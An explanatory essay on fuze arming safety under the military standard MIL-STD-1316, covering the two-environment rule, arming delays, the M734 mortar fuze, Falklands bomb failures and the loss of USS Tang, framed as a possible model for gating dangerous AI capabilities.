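# Fuze arming safety under MIL-STD-1316 and the gating of dangerous AI capabilities

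## What does a fuze have to prevent, and what is MIL-STD-1316?

A fuze is the part of a munition that keeps it safe until launch, arms it afterwards and sets it off at the target. In the United States, fuze designers have to follow MIL-STD-1316, a military standard meant to stop shells, bombs, rockets and missiles from exploding among the people who store, carry and fire them. Its central rule requires at least two independent safety features, each unlocked by a different physical condition, and a mechanism that delays arming until the munition is a safe distance away. The rule is also a possible model for keeping dangerous AI abilities locked until stated conditions hold.

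### From the factory to the target

A munition spends most of its life in crates, trucks and magazines, where it must not explode. *The Navy's Plans for Design Safety of Fuzes* (Corbin, 1967) lists what can go wrong: workers can leave out a part or fit it wrongly, handlers can drop or crush the weapon, trucks can collide and overturn, a storm or fire can reach stored weapons, and a crew preparing to launch can remove a safety device too early.

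At launch, the fuze has to detect that the weapon has left its launcher, which it does by sensing physical conditions such as the acceleration of firing. It must also wait to arm until an explosion would no longer endanger the crew. Near the target, a contact sensor, a proximity sensor or a timer gives the firing signal. *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026), a briefing from the Army office that manages fuzes, shows all these stages on a single timeline from manufacture to impact.

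A fuze's safety and arming device prevents arming until it has sensed the right conditions. Fowler (1999) wrote *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* to pass on thirty years of practice at the Navy's weapons laboratory in China Lake, California, to new engineers who would have fewer chances to learn by doing. Fowler explains that although MIL-STD-1316 uses the word "fuze" throughout, its design rules apply to the safety and arming device and normally not to the part that detects the target.

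### The explosive train and the two ways to make it safe

The main charge of a munition is hard to set off, which makes it safe enough to carry. To detonate it, designers use an explosive train, a chain in which a small, sensitive element starts a detonation, less sensitive elements pass it on and strengthen it, and the last element sets off the main charge. In the traditional design, the first element is a detonator containing a primary explosive, a material that a little heat, a knock or a weak electric current can set off. This sensitivity allows a small firing signal to start the train, but it is also dangerous because, as Fowler observes, energy on that scale is present in most surroundings.

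The older remedy is an interrupted explosive train, which keeps the detonator from setting off the rest of the chain if it fires by accident, such as after a fall. Until arming, a physical barrier separates the detonator from the rest of the chain, or one element is held out of line. Arming moves the barrier away or the element into line, and the safety features are locks on that movement.

The newer remedy is a non-interrupted explosive train, which has no barrier and no sensitive element. It contains only secondary explosives, which ordinary knocks and heat are very unlikely to set off, and in the designs Fowler describes, only one specific electrical pulse will start it. Safety then depends on withholding the energy for that pulse. Switches keep the firing circuit uncharged until arming, and each safety feature consists of a switch and the sensors and logic that control it. The foreword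 to the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1316E*, the revision before the current one, credits this option to rapid progress in solid-state electronics and in the devices that start the explosion.

Fowler warns that even with insensitive explosives, a fuze without a barrier can be unacceptably hazardous if its designers control the firing energy badly. Fowler treats the choice of explosive train as secondary to whether natural conditions could ever make the device dangerous. The choice does change which failure to look for. With a barrier, it is a lock that releases, while without one it may be a single switch that fails closed and lets the firing circuit charge.

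### What "armed" means

The Department of Defense defines a fuze as armed when "any firing stimulus can produce fuze function", and Fowler makes clear that this includes an unintended stimulus. This definition is broader than the everyday one, in which an armed weapon is one that is ready to work.

Under Revision E, an interrupted train counts as armed once a detonation would get past the barrier at least 0.5 percent of the time, at a confidence level of 95 percent. A train without a barrier counts as armed once the stimulus available to its first element reaches the "maximum no-fire stimulus", roughly the largest one that designers still expect to have no effect. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012) proposed a more precise threshold for this second kind of train, the energy that would set off the first element with a probability of 0.5 percent. Fowler sets a far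 lower threshold for a charging circuit, a chance of one in a million. By any of these thresholds, a fuze counts as armed once it has lost its protection, long before it is likely to work.

That is why Fowler counts accidental arming as a failure of the safety system whether or not the explosive train produces any output. A munition in this state has no defences left, so a knock or stray current could set it off. If engineers counted only explosions, they would treat a design as safe when luck alone had kept its armed fuzes from going off.

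### One failure in a million, and 99.5 percent reliability

According to Fowler, the Navy allows a safety and arming device no more than one safety failure in a million opportunities. The device must also work when the crew wants it to, with a reliability of up to 0.995 at 90 percent confidence. At 0.995, 5,000 in a million devices may fail to work, but only one may fail unsafely. That is a gap of nearly four orders of magnitude, though Fowler elsewhere puts the usual gap at two to three. MIL-STD-1316 covers only safety. It applies the one-in-a-million limit to the whole period before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence, and Department of Defense drafters allowed higher rates of premature arming once launch is under way.

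The targets conflict because of how the parts connect. To make a weapon more reliable, Corbin explained, an engineer adds a second component in parallel, so that either one will do. To make it safer, the engineer adds a second barrier in series, so that both have to give way. Every barrier that guards against an accident is therefore one more thing that has to open on the day. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each lock opens when it should 99.8 percent of the time and that the locks fail separately. The chance that all of them open is then

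- with two locks, 0.998² ≈ 0.996
- with three locks, 0.998³ ≈ 0.994

The third lock has already taken the design below 0.995, before anyone counts the detonator, the battery or the target sensor.

The safety figure also takes far more evidence to prove than the reliability figure. 460 trials without a failure would support a reliability of 0.995 at 90 percent confidence, but the same confidence in a failure rate of one in a million would take about 2.3 million trials without a failure. *Design Methodology for Safe and Arm Devices* (Sauerlaender, 2001) shows the Navy building 40 to 50 units for formal qualification. Testing on that scale cannot establish the safety figure, so engineers have to argue for it largely from the design and from analysis of how it could fail.

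Corbin saw a deeper difference between the two in the conditions each covers. Reliability is the probability that something works under stated conditions for a stated period. For its counterpart, Corbin proposed the term "unsafety", the probability of suffering the destructive force of one's own weapon, under any conditions, before intended launch and safe separation. A designer can specify the conditions of a normal flight but can't list every possible accident.

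A dud is a munition, or a part of one, that did not function when it was meant to. A fuze is a dud if it received all the right stimuli for arming and firing but did not set off the warhead. If the fuze instead sensed the wrong conditions for arming and stayed safe after launch, Fowler calls the munition "dudded" but does not call the fuze a dud, because it worked as designed. Someone who finds the unexploded weapon may be unable to tell which of these happened. Anyone judging the design needs to distinguish them, because counting fuzes that correctly stayed safe as defective would push engineers towards fuzes that arm too easily.

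Even when a fuze correctly stays unarmed, it leaves a hazard, because the warhead lies where it fell with its explosive intact. The U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center's *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024) lists unexploded ordnance among the concerns of a separate board that examines the safety of the whole weapon system.

### From single safety mechanisms to a standard

Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism and typically had no barrier in the explosive train, according to the U.S. Army DEVCOM Armaments Center, and their warheads were prone to going off unintentionally. The British No. 100 impact fuze, for example, had no safety shutter or bolt, according to the Museum of Technology's *WW1 No. 100 British Fuze (Fuse) with Cut Away*. Its only protection against premature ignition was a set of pins, which the gunners removed before loading. The ammunition of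 the period was also unreliable. Scientific American's *King of the Battlefield, 1916* estimates that perhaps as many as a third of the billion or so shells fired in that war were duds, and attributes this to a long chain of manufacture, shipping and preparation, not to the fuzes alone.

A fuze must sense two separate physical conditions, called independent environments, before it arms. This requirement dates from the fuzes of the Second World War. The Armaments Center's engineers describe most of the safety requirements in their field as "paid for with the lives of soldiers and civilians".

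In 1953 the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance issued fuze safety objectives, which stood unchanged for more than a decade. A review group met in 1965, and its recommendations led to MIL-STD-1316 (Navy), dated 16 June 1967. Corbin described the document as an interim publication, and it was less strict than later versions. It required a barrier in any fuze with sensitive explosives, but a failure rate below one in a million and at least two independent arming mechanisms in series were only objectives, because the group recognised that some fuzes could not feasibly meet them. Both had become requirements by the time Fowler wrote.

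The Defense Department issued revision A, *Fuze, design safety, criteria for*, on 17 September 1970. It replaced both the Navy document and a separate standard of May 1969, MIL-STD-332 (MU). Revision D added guidelines for electronic safety and arming devices in 1991. Janow, who chaired the Army's fuze safety board, called the plans for revision F the most comprehensive changes since then. The drafters first meant revision F to supplement STANAG 4187, the equivalent NATO standard, but later decided that it should stand alone.

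Revision F came out on 18 August 2017 and is still the current version. A validation notice followed on 27 February 2023 (SAI Global, *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F Notice 1*, 2023). Ostar-Exel and Picinic reported that work on revision G had started by August 2026. They name hypersonic weapons, unmanned systems, new logic devices and machine learning as technologies that now affect fuze standards. Some of that machine learning is already in service. *Picatinny's Army Fuze Safety Review Board provides safety behind the scenes* (Barth, 2026) mentions fuzes that use artificial intelligence to detect targets.

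### What the standard leaves out, and who certifies a design

MIL-STD-1316 does not cover every explosive device. The Department of Defense excluded these from revision E:

- nuclear weapon systems and their trainers
- hand grenades
- flares and signals from hand-held devices
- ordnance that people put in place by hand
- pyrotechnic countermeasures

Hand-placed ordnance has its own standard, MIL-STD-1911, and a single set of rules would fit badly. A thrown grenade, for example, doesn't spin and accelerates too little to work an arming mechanism, so the soldier has to arm it by hand.

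For munitions that the standard covers, a safety board of the relevant service, not the manufacturer, certifies that a design complies. The Department of Defense requires designers to present every new or altered design, and every new use of an old one, to the board for evaluation. The Army, the Navy and the Air Force each have such a board. The Army's dates from 1970 and has seven voting members from different commands, with 13 expert advisers. The boards insist on knowing in detail how a fuze works, a requirement that the Armaments Center sums up as "no secret sauce". In the Navy process that Sauerlaender describes, designers brief the board before they build prototypes, and the board gives one approval before operational testing and another before the weapon enters service.

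A different body, the Fuze Engineering Standardization Working Group, writes the standard, and the safety authorities comment on its final drafts. The separation is incomplete because the Army Fuze Management Office chairs both the working group and the Army's board, which Barth calls independent.

### The question for AI

Capability gating means making a dangerous ability of an AI system usable only when stated conditions, called gate conditions, hold. For instance, an ability to break into computer networks might stay locked until the developer has confirmed who the user is and the network's owner has agreed to the test. This resembles a fuze, but there are reasons to doubt the comparison. A shell leaves the gun once, with an acceleration that nothing in a warehouse matches. A request to an AI model may be only text, and one well-prepared lie might satisfy several conditions at once. Whether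 requiring several independent conditions is sound design for a dangerous AI capability depends on why the rule works in a fuze and how much of that reasoning applies to software.

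## How does a fuze tell that it has been launched?

A fuze detects a launch by sensing physical conditions. Its designers look for conditions that every launch produces and that nothing earlier in the weapon's life does, which they call arming environments. Sauerlaender ranks the choice of arming environments as the most important decision in the design and advises engineers to make it before they start on the mechanism.

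### The two-environment rule

The basic rule requires at least two independent safety features, released by different environments. As Fowler sets it out, it has two further parts:

- Designers should avoid any environment, at any strength, that the fuze might meet before the launch begins.
- At least one feature must respond to something that happens after the munition first moves or after it has left the launcher.

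Fowler phrases the warning about pre-launch conditions as advice rather than a requirement. This fits Sauerlaender's observation that very few usable environments occur only during or after launch.

The requirement to wait for motion protects a crew preparing to fire. The crew may connect cables, switch on power and remove pins, then call off the launch. If those steps alone could release both safety features, the crew would be standing next to an armed weapon.

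Fowler allows an action that starts the launch to count as an environment, in place of a physical condition, if its signal irreversibly commits the munition to complete the launch. A switch that a pilot can turn back off does not qualify. A qualifying command can release only one of the two features, because the other cannot be released until the munition moves.

The standard requires two safety features partly because, as Fowler argues, designers can find two distinct, usable stimuli in most launches. Fowler also argues that two features with modest failure rates can together achieve a very low failure rate if they fail independently.

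### The M734 mortar fuze

The M734, a fuze for American mortar shells, shows the rule at work. The Army's Harry Diamond Laboratories developed it in the 1970s for a light 60 mm mortar, and the Army later extended it to 81 mm and 120 mm shells. It arms in four steps:

1. In storage, the detonators sit half a turn out of line with the next element of the explosive train. A spring pushes them towards alignment, and two locks hold them back.
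2. When the mortar fires, the shell accelerates so hard that loose parts inside it press backwards. Engineers call this effect setback, and it releases the first lock.
3. In flight, air enters the nose and spins a small turbine. The turbine's shaft gradually unscrews a jackscrew, a threaded rod that serves as the second lock.
4. After a set number of turns the jackscrew comes free, and the spring swings the detonators into line. By then the shell should be at least 100 metres from the mortar.

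The turbine also generates the electricity for the fuze's electronics, so the firing circuit has no power until the shell is flying.

An accident can partly imitate either condition, but rarely both. A shell that falls from a truck gets a jolt but no sustained airflow, while one lying in a gale gets only the airflow. The designers also set each lock so that a weak version of its condition won't release it. L3Harris's (2021) data sheet for the M734A1, the improved version of the fuze, gives 70 feet per second (21 m/s) as the smallest change of speed that can have an effect in a drop. A shell would have to fall about 23 metres to reach that speed, so an ordinary fall stays below it however hard the ground is. Magnetic attraction holds the turbine's shaft still until the airflow reaches a minimum speed (Campagnuolo and Fine, 1983, *Present Capability of Ram Air-Driven Alternators Developed at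 HDL*).

Harry Diamond Laboratories' *Development of an Air-Driven Alternator for the XM734 Light-Weight Company Mortar Fuze* (1977) reports that in early test units of the second lock, the turbine spun too fast and the fuzes armed less than 100 metres from the gun. The engineers cut away part of the blade tips so that the blades bent outwards at high speed and caught less air. This slowed the turbine on fast shots and hardly affected it on slow ones.

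Too little drag on the turbine had endangered the crew, but the same lock also produced duds when the drag was too high. When the engineers chilled fuzes to −40 °C and fired them with the smallest charge, the fuzes did not arm. The engineers suspected the oil in the turbine's bearings, which thickens in the cold. In the laboratory, a turbine with oil-soaked bearings took 2.4 seconds to get up to speed at −40 °C, compared with 1.5 seconds at room temperature. With only a thin film of oil, it took a tenth of a second longer in the cold.

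The sources disagree about the arming distance. Campagnuolo and Fine put arming "usually within" the first 100 metres, while Harry Diamond Laboratories' earlier report gives 100 metres as the specified minimum. L3Harris's figures for the M734A1 support the minimum, with no fuzes armed at 100 metres and all armed by 300.

### Why a timer would not do

A timer that setback started would be simpler than a turbine, but mortar crews fire at very different speeds, depending on how much propellant they use. The slowest launch that the M734's designers had to allow for was about 45 m/s. Campagnuolo and Fine give 800 feet per second, or 244 m/s, as the upper end of the range. If the shell kept its launch speed, a fixed timer would give these arming distances:

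| Timer setting | Slow shell (45 m/s) | Fast shell (244 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 seconds, to suit the slow shell | 100 m | about 540 m |
| 0.41 seconds, to suit the fast shell | about 18 m | 100 m |

The longer setting would make the fast shell useless against targets within half a kilometre, and the shorter one would let the slow shell arm 18 metres from its crew.

A turbine comes closer to measuring distance. If it spun at a rate exactly proportional to the shell's speed, a fixed number of turns would correspond to the same distance at any speed. Real turbines only approximate this, which helps to explain why the M734A1's arming distances can spread over 200 metres.

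The timer has a second weakness, which would remain even if every shell flew at the same speed. It provides no evidence of flight beyond the release of the setback lock. If a freak accident released the lock in a truck, the timer would run out and the fuze would arm there. The turbine needs air to keep flowing through the nose for the whole delay, so it provides further evidence that the shell is in flight.

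### A third condition at the top of the flight

Unlike the original fuze, the M734A1 keeps its electrical firing circuit unpowered until the estimated time at which the shell reaches the highest point of its path. A microprocessor makes this estimate from the frequencies of the fuze's radar and its turbine. L3Harris describes the purpose as "overhead safety", since friendly troops may be under the rising shell. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army Fields 3 Millionth M734A1 Mortar Fuze* reports that Army programme documents credit the fuze with eliminating "up-leg early functions", meaning shells that explode on the way up.

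The M734A1 is still a two-environment fuze. L3Harris counts two environmental safety features and lists the sensor for the top of the flight separately. The detonators still swing into line between 100 and 300 metres, and the standard defines the fuze as armed from that moment. The top-of-flight condition blocks only the electrical firing signal, which three of the fuze's four settings use. The fourth setting, a mechanical delay that lets the shell penetrate before it bursts, works without the circuit.

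### What makes good evidence of a launch

Under Sauerlaender's checklist, designers list every circumstance in which a candidate condition might occur, "even unusual ones", and record the condition's strength, duration and probability in each. If the condition is not unique to launch, they look for a difference in strength or duration that distinguishes launch from the other circumstances. The 70 feet per second in the M734A1's data sheet is one such dividing line.

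Fowler warns against choosing an arming condition because it is easy to sense, even though the weapon may encounter it in storage or transport. Fowler also warns against relying on something that the weapon itself can produce. Many missiles carry a thermal battery, which stays inactive until something ignites it, and these batteries are known to ignite by accident. If battery power counted as an arming environment, accidental ignition would release a safety feature while the missile was still in the magazine. Fowler prefers acceleration, air pressure or the physical motion of launch, which come from outside the weapon.

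The fuze should also sense the condition as directly as possible. In the simplest design, acceleration pushes a weight and the weight moves the lock. Sauerlaender contrasts this with an electrical version, in which a sensor converts the acceleration into a signal, wires carry it to an amplifier and a processor, a second amplifier strengthens it, and a motor or small explosive device turns it into motion. Each conversion adds parts that can fail, and a stray signal could enter through any of the wires and be mistaken for a launch.

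A strong stimulus is hard to produce by accident. If a stimulus lasts, the fuze can keep checking for it and hold the last safety feature closed until the weapon has reached a safe distance. Setback in a mortar is strong but ends when the shell leaves the tube, so the fuze cannot use it to measure the first 100 metres of flight, though it can use airflow. In a missile whose motor burns for long enough, acceleration alone can serve both purposes, although the rule still requires a second environment.

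Fowler also recommends taking the energy for arming from the launch. Fowler describes a missile fuze in which a spring turns the explosive train into line, as in the M734, but air pressure in flight compresses the spring. Before launch the spring has too little energy to arm the fuze, even if both locks fail. The M734's spring is already loaded when the shell is in its crate, so safety depends entirely on the locks. The plans for revision F of the standard, as Janow presented them, favoured energy from the launch over stored energy. Designers who used stored energy would have to show that no failure of its source could make the fuze exceed its permitted failure rates.

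Fowler's last recommendations are to make a fuze safer by requiring the stimuli to arrive in a particular order and within a short period. If air starts to flow through a shell's nose a fraction of a second after a violent push, that suggests a launch, whereas the same airflow a day later suggests that the shell was handled roughly and then exposed to bad weather.

Launch acceleration meets most of these criteria in missiles, and the Navy built its Mark series of safety and arming devices around it. Fowler reports that more than 175,000 of them had entered service since 1957 without a safety failure. That record is not enough to confirm a failure rate of one in a million. If each device counts as one opportunity for failure, zero failures in 175,000 is compatible, at 90 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as about one in 76,000.

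### Environments and events

The Department of Defense defines an environment as a specific physical condition that the fuze may meet. Army reviewers distinguish this from an event, something that happens within the munition. Janow, in *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board*, gives these examples of events:

- the munition reaches the top of its flight
- the guidance system reports "good guidance"
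- the umbilical, the cable between launcher and missile, disconnects
- the control surfaces unfold
- the side thrusters fire

The board wants safety features to respond to environments rather than events "where possible". Events are weaker evidence because they can happen without a launch. A technician can unplug an umbilical on a workbench, and a faulty computer can send a "good guidance" signal while the missile is still in its crate. The fuze also depends on other parts of the weapon to report the event, and those parts may not meet the fuze's safety requirements. An environment such as acceleration acts on the fuze directly, whatever state the rest of the missile is in.

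In *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I*, Lalbahadur (2018) asks fuze engineers why a proposed first arming environment is not valid. It consists of three signals: an intent-to-launch signal from the launcher, the disconnection of the umbilical one second later, and then confirmation from the missile's guidance processor that its accelerometer has measured 10 g for eight seconds. The possible answers are that the launch signal is an event, that the disconnection is an event, that both are events, or that the fuze does not sense the acceleration directly.

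All of the objections have merit. The acceleration is a real physical condition, and eight seconds at 10 g would be hard to reproduce in a warehouse, but the fuze receives only the processor's report of it. Fowler's exception for launch commands covers the first signal only if that signal also irreversibly commits the missile to launch. Many gate conditions for AI capabilities would resemble this proposal, because they would reach the gate as reports from other systems.

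The board does not ban events altogether. Where a second environment is very difficult to sense, Janow allows an event if the designer adds logic to restrict it, such as a time window in which it must occur. An umbilical that disconnects at the expected moment after a launch command is better evidence of a launch than one that disconnects at any time.

### Why acceleration and velocity count as one

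Janow considers two features independent only if the failure or subversion of one does not affect the other and the two sense different environments. Janow adds that "velocity and acceleration are not different" and that the board would not accept two setback locks, even if they were physically separate.

Velocity is accumulated acceleration, so a lock that calculates speed from an accelerometer responds to the same push as a setback lock. Building the two from separate parts protects against a broken part, but any accident violent and long enough to release one may still release the other.

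The M734 follows this rule, even though Campagnuolo and Fine call its second condition "air velocity". Its turbine needs air to move through the nose and does not calculate speed from the launch acceleration, so a jolt alone cannot meet the condition. In a real launch the two conditions always occur together, because a shell that leaves the tube at speed meets the air at speed. They count as different because one can occur without the other in an accident, which is what the safety features guard against.

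Janow makes one exception, for multistage rockets. Each stage produces its own pattern of acceleration, and a designer may use two of these if the fuze also requires the right interval between them. A single accident is unlikely to imitate two burns with the correct pause between them.

### When a second environment is hard to find

Fowler notes that bomb fuzes tend to be much more complex than missile fuzes, because a bomb meets few conditions after release that it has not met before. A missile's motor gives it a stronger push than it gets at any other stage of its life, but a bomb simply falls, so its fuze has no such push to sense. Air rushes past the falling bomb, but it also did so while the bomb hung under the aircraft's wing. The fuze therefore has to detect release from small differences, which takes more parts and more analysis to design.

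Some gun-fired rounds raise a similar problem. Janow describes fuzes that receive a command to arm and burst at a chosen point, often after flying over friendly troops. In some of these designs, setback released the only true lock, and a small piston later moved the barrier, breaking a tab that blocked it. Janow acknowledges that this violated the principle of dual safety because the tab was "a block, not a lock". Janow also acknowledges that the piston ran on stored energy, which the standards discourage.

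The board accepted the design anyway. Testers had shaken and jolted fuzes with the setback lock missing, pistons of this type had no history of firing without the correct signals, and freeing the barrier in any credible accident would still have taken two failures. Janow nonetheless ended by asking the industry whether there was a better way. The board treated the rule as a means to an end, giving up a second lock only after it had evidence that one failure could not release the barrier.

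### One certificate for one application

The safety of a fuze depends on the weapon it is used in, because the evidence of launch differs between weapons. Fowler gives the example of a device that arms on acceleration, proposed for a munition that never exceeds 1 g. The device may have a perfect record, but it would never arm in the new weapon. The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. A level of acceleration or airflow that occurs only at launch in one weapon may be routine in another, such as one that spends hours under the wing of a fast aircraft.

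The Army's board therefore certifies only a specific configuration of a fuze in a specific application. Janow complained that some contractors and Defense Department staff had wrongly implied to potential customers that a certified design would "automatically" receive certification elsewhere. The board also reviews fuzes that the Army adapts from other services or takes from abroad.

Engineers can still use earlier test results when a fuze moves to a new weapon. Fowler says that the conditions for which they have qualified a device seldom cover everything it will meet in the new application, so they carry out a "delta" qualification for the new conditions. This avoids repeating earlier tests, but it cannot help if the new weapon lacks the environments on which the device depends. Fowler considers the device unsuitable in that case, whatever its record elsewhere.

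## Why must arming wait for safe separation, and what does waiting cost?

A munition that explodes just after leaving its launcher can kill the people who fired it, so Fowler requires every safety and arming device to have an arming delay. The delay starts at launch and ends once the weapon has left the "safe-separation envelope", the space around the launcher in which an explosion would endanger the crew. The weapon can't detonate against a target during the delay, so a longer delay protects the crew better but also increases the distance within which an enemy is safe from the weapon.

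### How far is far enough

According to Janow, the Army's safety board defines the safe separation distance as the distance from the munition at which the launch crew has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being hit by a dangerous fragment. A fragment counts as dangerous if it has a 50 percent chance of breaking exposed skin.

The rule is strict about injury because it counts a fragment that barely breaks the skin as dangerous, though such a fragment is far from lethal. Its risk limit also applies only once the munition has exploded. The risk per launch is much lower because early explosions are rare. If one munition in 1,000 exploded at exactly this distance, a dangerous fragment would hit the crew about once in ten million launches.

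Simple geometry gives a rough estimate of the safe separation distance. Suppose a warhead throws its fragments evenly in all directions. At 100 metres they have spread over a sphere with an area of about 126,000 square metres, and a person who exposes half a square metre to them covers about one part in 250,000 of it. To keep the chance of a hit at 1 in 10,000, no more than about 25 of the warhead's fragments can still be dangerous at that range. A warhead with 100 dangerous fragments would need 200 metres if none of them slowed down. Real fragments slow down and fly more densely in some directions than in others, so engineers have to work from the actual munition's fragment pattern.

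This calculation doesn't involve the fuze, and Janow stresses that safe separation "has nothing to do with fuze functioning". If engineers fit the same fuze to a larger warhead, it will arm at the same distance, but the crew will need to be farther away. This is another reason for the board to certify a fuze for one application at a time.

Janow also warns against confusing safe separation with three other distances:

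| Distance | What it describes | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Safe separation | How far the crew must be from an explosion | The munition's fragments |
| Arming | How far the munition travels before the fuze arms | The fuze |
| Safe escape | How far an aircraft must be from its own exploding weapon | The fragments, and the aircraft's speed, height and path |
| Minimum engagement | The shortest range at which the weapon has to work | The fighting it is meant for |

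Lalbahadur illustrates the first two with cars travelling at 50 miles per hour, for which road safety authorities have set a safe gap of five car lengths. A fuze that armed at 5.1 car lengths would arm just outside the danger zone, and one that armed at three would arm well inside it.

Fuzes of one type do not all arm at the same distance. The earliest must arm beyond the safe separation distance to protect the crew, but the crew can rely on the weapon only against targets beyond the distance at which the latest arm. The minimum range for reliable use therefore depends on the variation between fuzes as well as on the safe separation distance. The M734A1 mortar fuze, for example, arms between 100 and 300 metres, so a target at 150 metres is far enough away for some fuzes and too close for others.

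### When the target can shoot back

Fowler accepts that some weapons need a smaller envelope. A crew that cannot hit a nearby enemy may die from the enemy's fire, so designers have to balance that risk against the danger from the crew's own weapon.

Under the Army's definition, a round that bursts at the safe separation distance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the crew with a fragment. If it bursts on a target at half that distance, the fragments are at least four times as dense when they reach the crew, so the chance of a hit rises to at least 1 in 2,500. It rises somewhat further because the fragments have had less time to slow down. The crew runs this risk every time the weapon works properly at that range, not only when it malfunctions. Even so, an enemy soldier with a rifle at the same distance is likely to be a much greater threat.

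This argument supports a shorter arming delay only for weapons that crews will use at close quarters, since a weapon fired only at distant targets would gain nothing from one. It also doesn't justify relaxing the locks that keep a munition safe in storage, where there is no enemy threat to weigh against the risk.

### Rounds that arm on command

These pressures all apply to airburst rounds, which explode in the air at a chosen point. Janow explains that the Army wanted them for fighting in towns and against enemies behind obstacles. Most are medium-calibre rounds with small warheads, so they must burst very close to the target. The weapon's fire control system gives the fuze the distance or setting, and the fuze arms and fires at almost the same moment.

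On a long shot, arming only at the bursting point is safer than arming at a fixed distance, because the round spends almost none of its flight armed. For example, a round that arms 60 metres from the gun and bursts at 500 flies 440 metres armed, perhaps over friendly troops. Janow reports that some traditional fuzes could not provide this protection, while others were not accurate enough.

On a short shot, the same design can have the opposite effect. Janow acknowledges that the crew may need an airburst at a target so close that the minimum engagement distance is shorter than the safe separation distance. The fuze must then be able to arm before it reaches safe separation, which the standard would normally forbid.

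The board separately decided to accept a breakable tab instead of a second lock in some of these rounds, based on evidence about accidents. It tested the tab without the setback lock, and also considered what would happen if the small piston that breaks the tab fired too early with the lock in place. The piston had to be unable to free the barrier in that case. The standard environmental tests for fuzes raised no safety problems either.

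This is good evidence about storage, transport and loading, but weaker evidence about flight, because a normal launch releases the setback lock. From then until the bursting point, one false firing of the piston would arm the round, so the crew's protection early in flight depends heavily on the circuit that sends the command. Janow preferred a design in which stored energy only frees the barrier and the forces of flight move it into the armed position. If such a device fired by accident on a bench, it would release the barrier, but the forces needed to move it would be absent.

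### The bombs that did not explode in the Falklands

The Falklands War shows what can happen when a weapon reaches its target before its fuze has armed. Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in April 1982, and Britain sent a fleet to recover them. Argentine pilots attacked the ships mostly with unguided 500- and 1,000-pound bombs. The pilots flew in very low, below the ships' radar horizon.

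Many of the bombs hit ships but did not explode. The U.S. Department of the Navy's *Lessons of the Falklands* (1983) counts six British ships lost to all causes and nine more hit by bombs that could have destroyed them but did not detonate. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, 25 bombs struck 14 ships and only 11 of the bombs exploded, a failure rate of 56 percent.

Faulty parts alone are unlikely to explain a rate like that. If the bombs had met the 0.995 reliability that American designers aim for, a batch of 25 would have had only about a 12 percent chance of containing any failures. Fourteen failures suggest that something about the attacks was preventing the fuzes from working.

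Hezsely (1988), a Canadian air force officer, blames the bombs' failure to explode on their fuzing combined with the extremely low height of release. *Argentine Air Power in the Falklands War* notes that many bombs lodged in the ships or passed right through them. These details are consistent with two different faults. A bomb may have struck before its arming delay was over, so it could not explode. Or it may have been armed, but with such a long delay between impact and explosion that it passed through the thin-sided ship before it was due to fire.

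Hezsely does not say how many failures each cause produced, so the total is not a reliable count of fuzes that had not finished arming. Weapons and Warfare is more specific about two bombs that hit the frigate HMS Argonaut, attributing their failure to Skyhawk jets flying too low for the fuzes to arm.

The time available was short. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb dropped from level flight takes 11 seconds to fall 600 metres, 5.5 seconds to fall 150 metres and only 1.7 seconds to fall 15 metres. With an arming delay of, say, five seconds (an invented figure), the bomb would arm before impact in the first two drops, but in the third it would land unarmed and be useless.

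The delay was meant to protect the pilot. An ordinary bomb keeps most of the aircraft's forward speed as it falls, so an aircraft that flies straight on is almost directly above the bomb when it lands. Naval Gazing (2019), a blog on naval history, notes that bombs throw fragments upwards as well as outwards, and that designers set fuzes to keep bombs from exploding beneath low-flying aircraft. After a drop from 15 metres, the aircraft might be only 15 metres from the explosion. A fuze still unarmed on impact had worked correctly by Fowler's definition, even though the attack had failed.

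Pilots could have given the fuzes more time to arm by releasing their bombs from higher up, but they flew low to evade the British defences and survive. The Department of the Navy praises their courage in flying so close, and adds that "inattention to ordnance fuzing can negate the best military performance". With a shorter arming delay, more bombs would have exploded, and the pilots would have been exposed to more fragments from them.

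High-drag bombs offered a better solution. Argentina at War, a blog on the conflict, describes fins that opened after release and slowed the bomb so that the aircraft could get ahead of it. If an aircraft flies at 200 metres per second and drag halves the bomb's average forward speed, a bomb that falls for 1.7 seconds lands 170 metres behind the aircraft. That distance makes a short arming delay much easier to justify. According to Naval Gazing, the Argentines did not always use such bombs. It is unclear how much they also changed their fuze settings as the war went on.

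Bombs that failed to explode were still dangerous to the British. Weapons and Warfare reports that one of the two bombs on Argonaut set off an explosion in a missile magazine, and two sailors died. Another frigate, HMS Antelope, sank after an unexploded bomb went off while a disposal team worked on it.

### USS Tang and the torpedo that came back

In the Falklands, the arming delay was too long for the attack. When the American submarine USS Tang was lost, one of its own weapons had completed its arming delay and was still a danger to the crew.

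On the night of 24 October 1944, the submarine Tang was attacking Japanese ships in the Formosa Strait, between Taiwan and China. According to the Navy's war damage report, *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, the crew spent about an hour checking their last two torpedoes and saw that the steering mechanisms moved freely. The first ran straight towards its target. The second turned sharply left as soon as it came out of the tube, broke the surface and began to circle. Tang's captain ordered emergency speed and tried to turn out of its path, but the torpedo hit the submarine near the stern about 20 seconds after it was fired. The Navy Department Library's *Tang (SS 306)* records that only nine men survived.

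The torpedo's exploder, the device that armed and fired it, had a small propeller called an impeller. As the torpedo moved forward, the water turned the impeller, which drove a train of gears. *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)* gives the normal arming point as roughly 200 yards, or 12 seconds at the torpedo's speed of about 29 knots. The exploder therefore measured how far the torpedo had moved through the water and could not measure how far away Tang was.

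The distance a torpedo has run is nearly the same as its distance from the launcher on a straight run, but not on a circular one. In 20 seconds at 29 knots, a torpedo covers about 325 yards. If this one followed a perfect circle, and if we ignore Tang's own movement, the circle was only about 100 yards across. The torpedo would have armed after 200 yards of travel without ever being much more than 100 yards from where it started, with about eight seconds left to come back. The real path was less regular because the torpedo was leaping in and out of the water and Tang was moving, but distance run was clearly only a proxy for distance from the launcher. Any delay on a torpedo or an AI system can end while the danger remains if it is based on something easier to measure than the danger itself.

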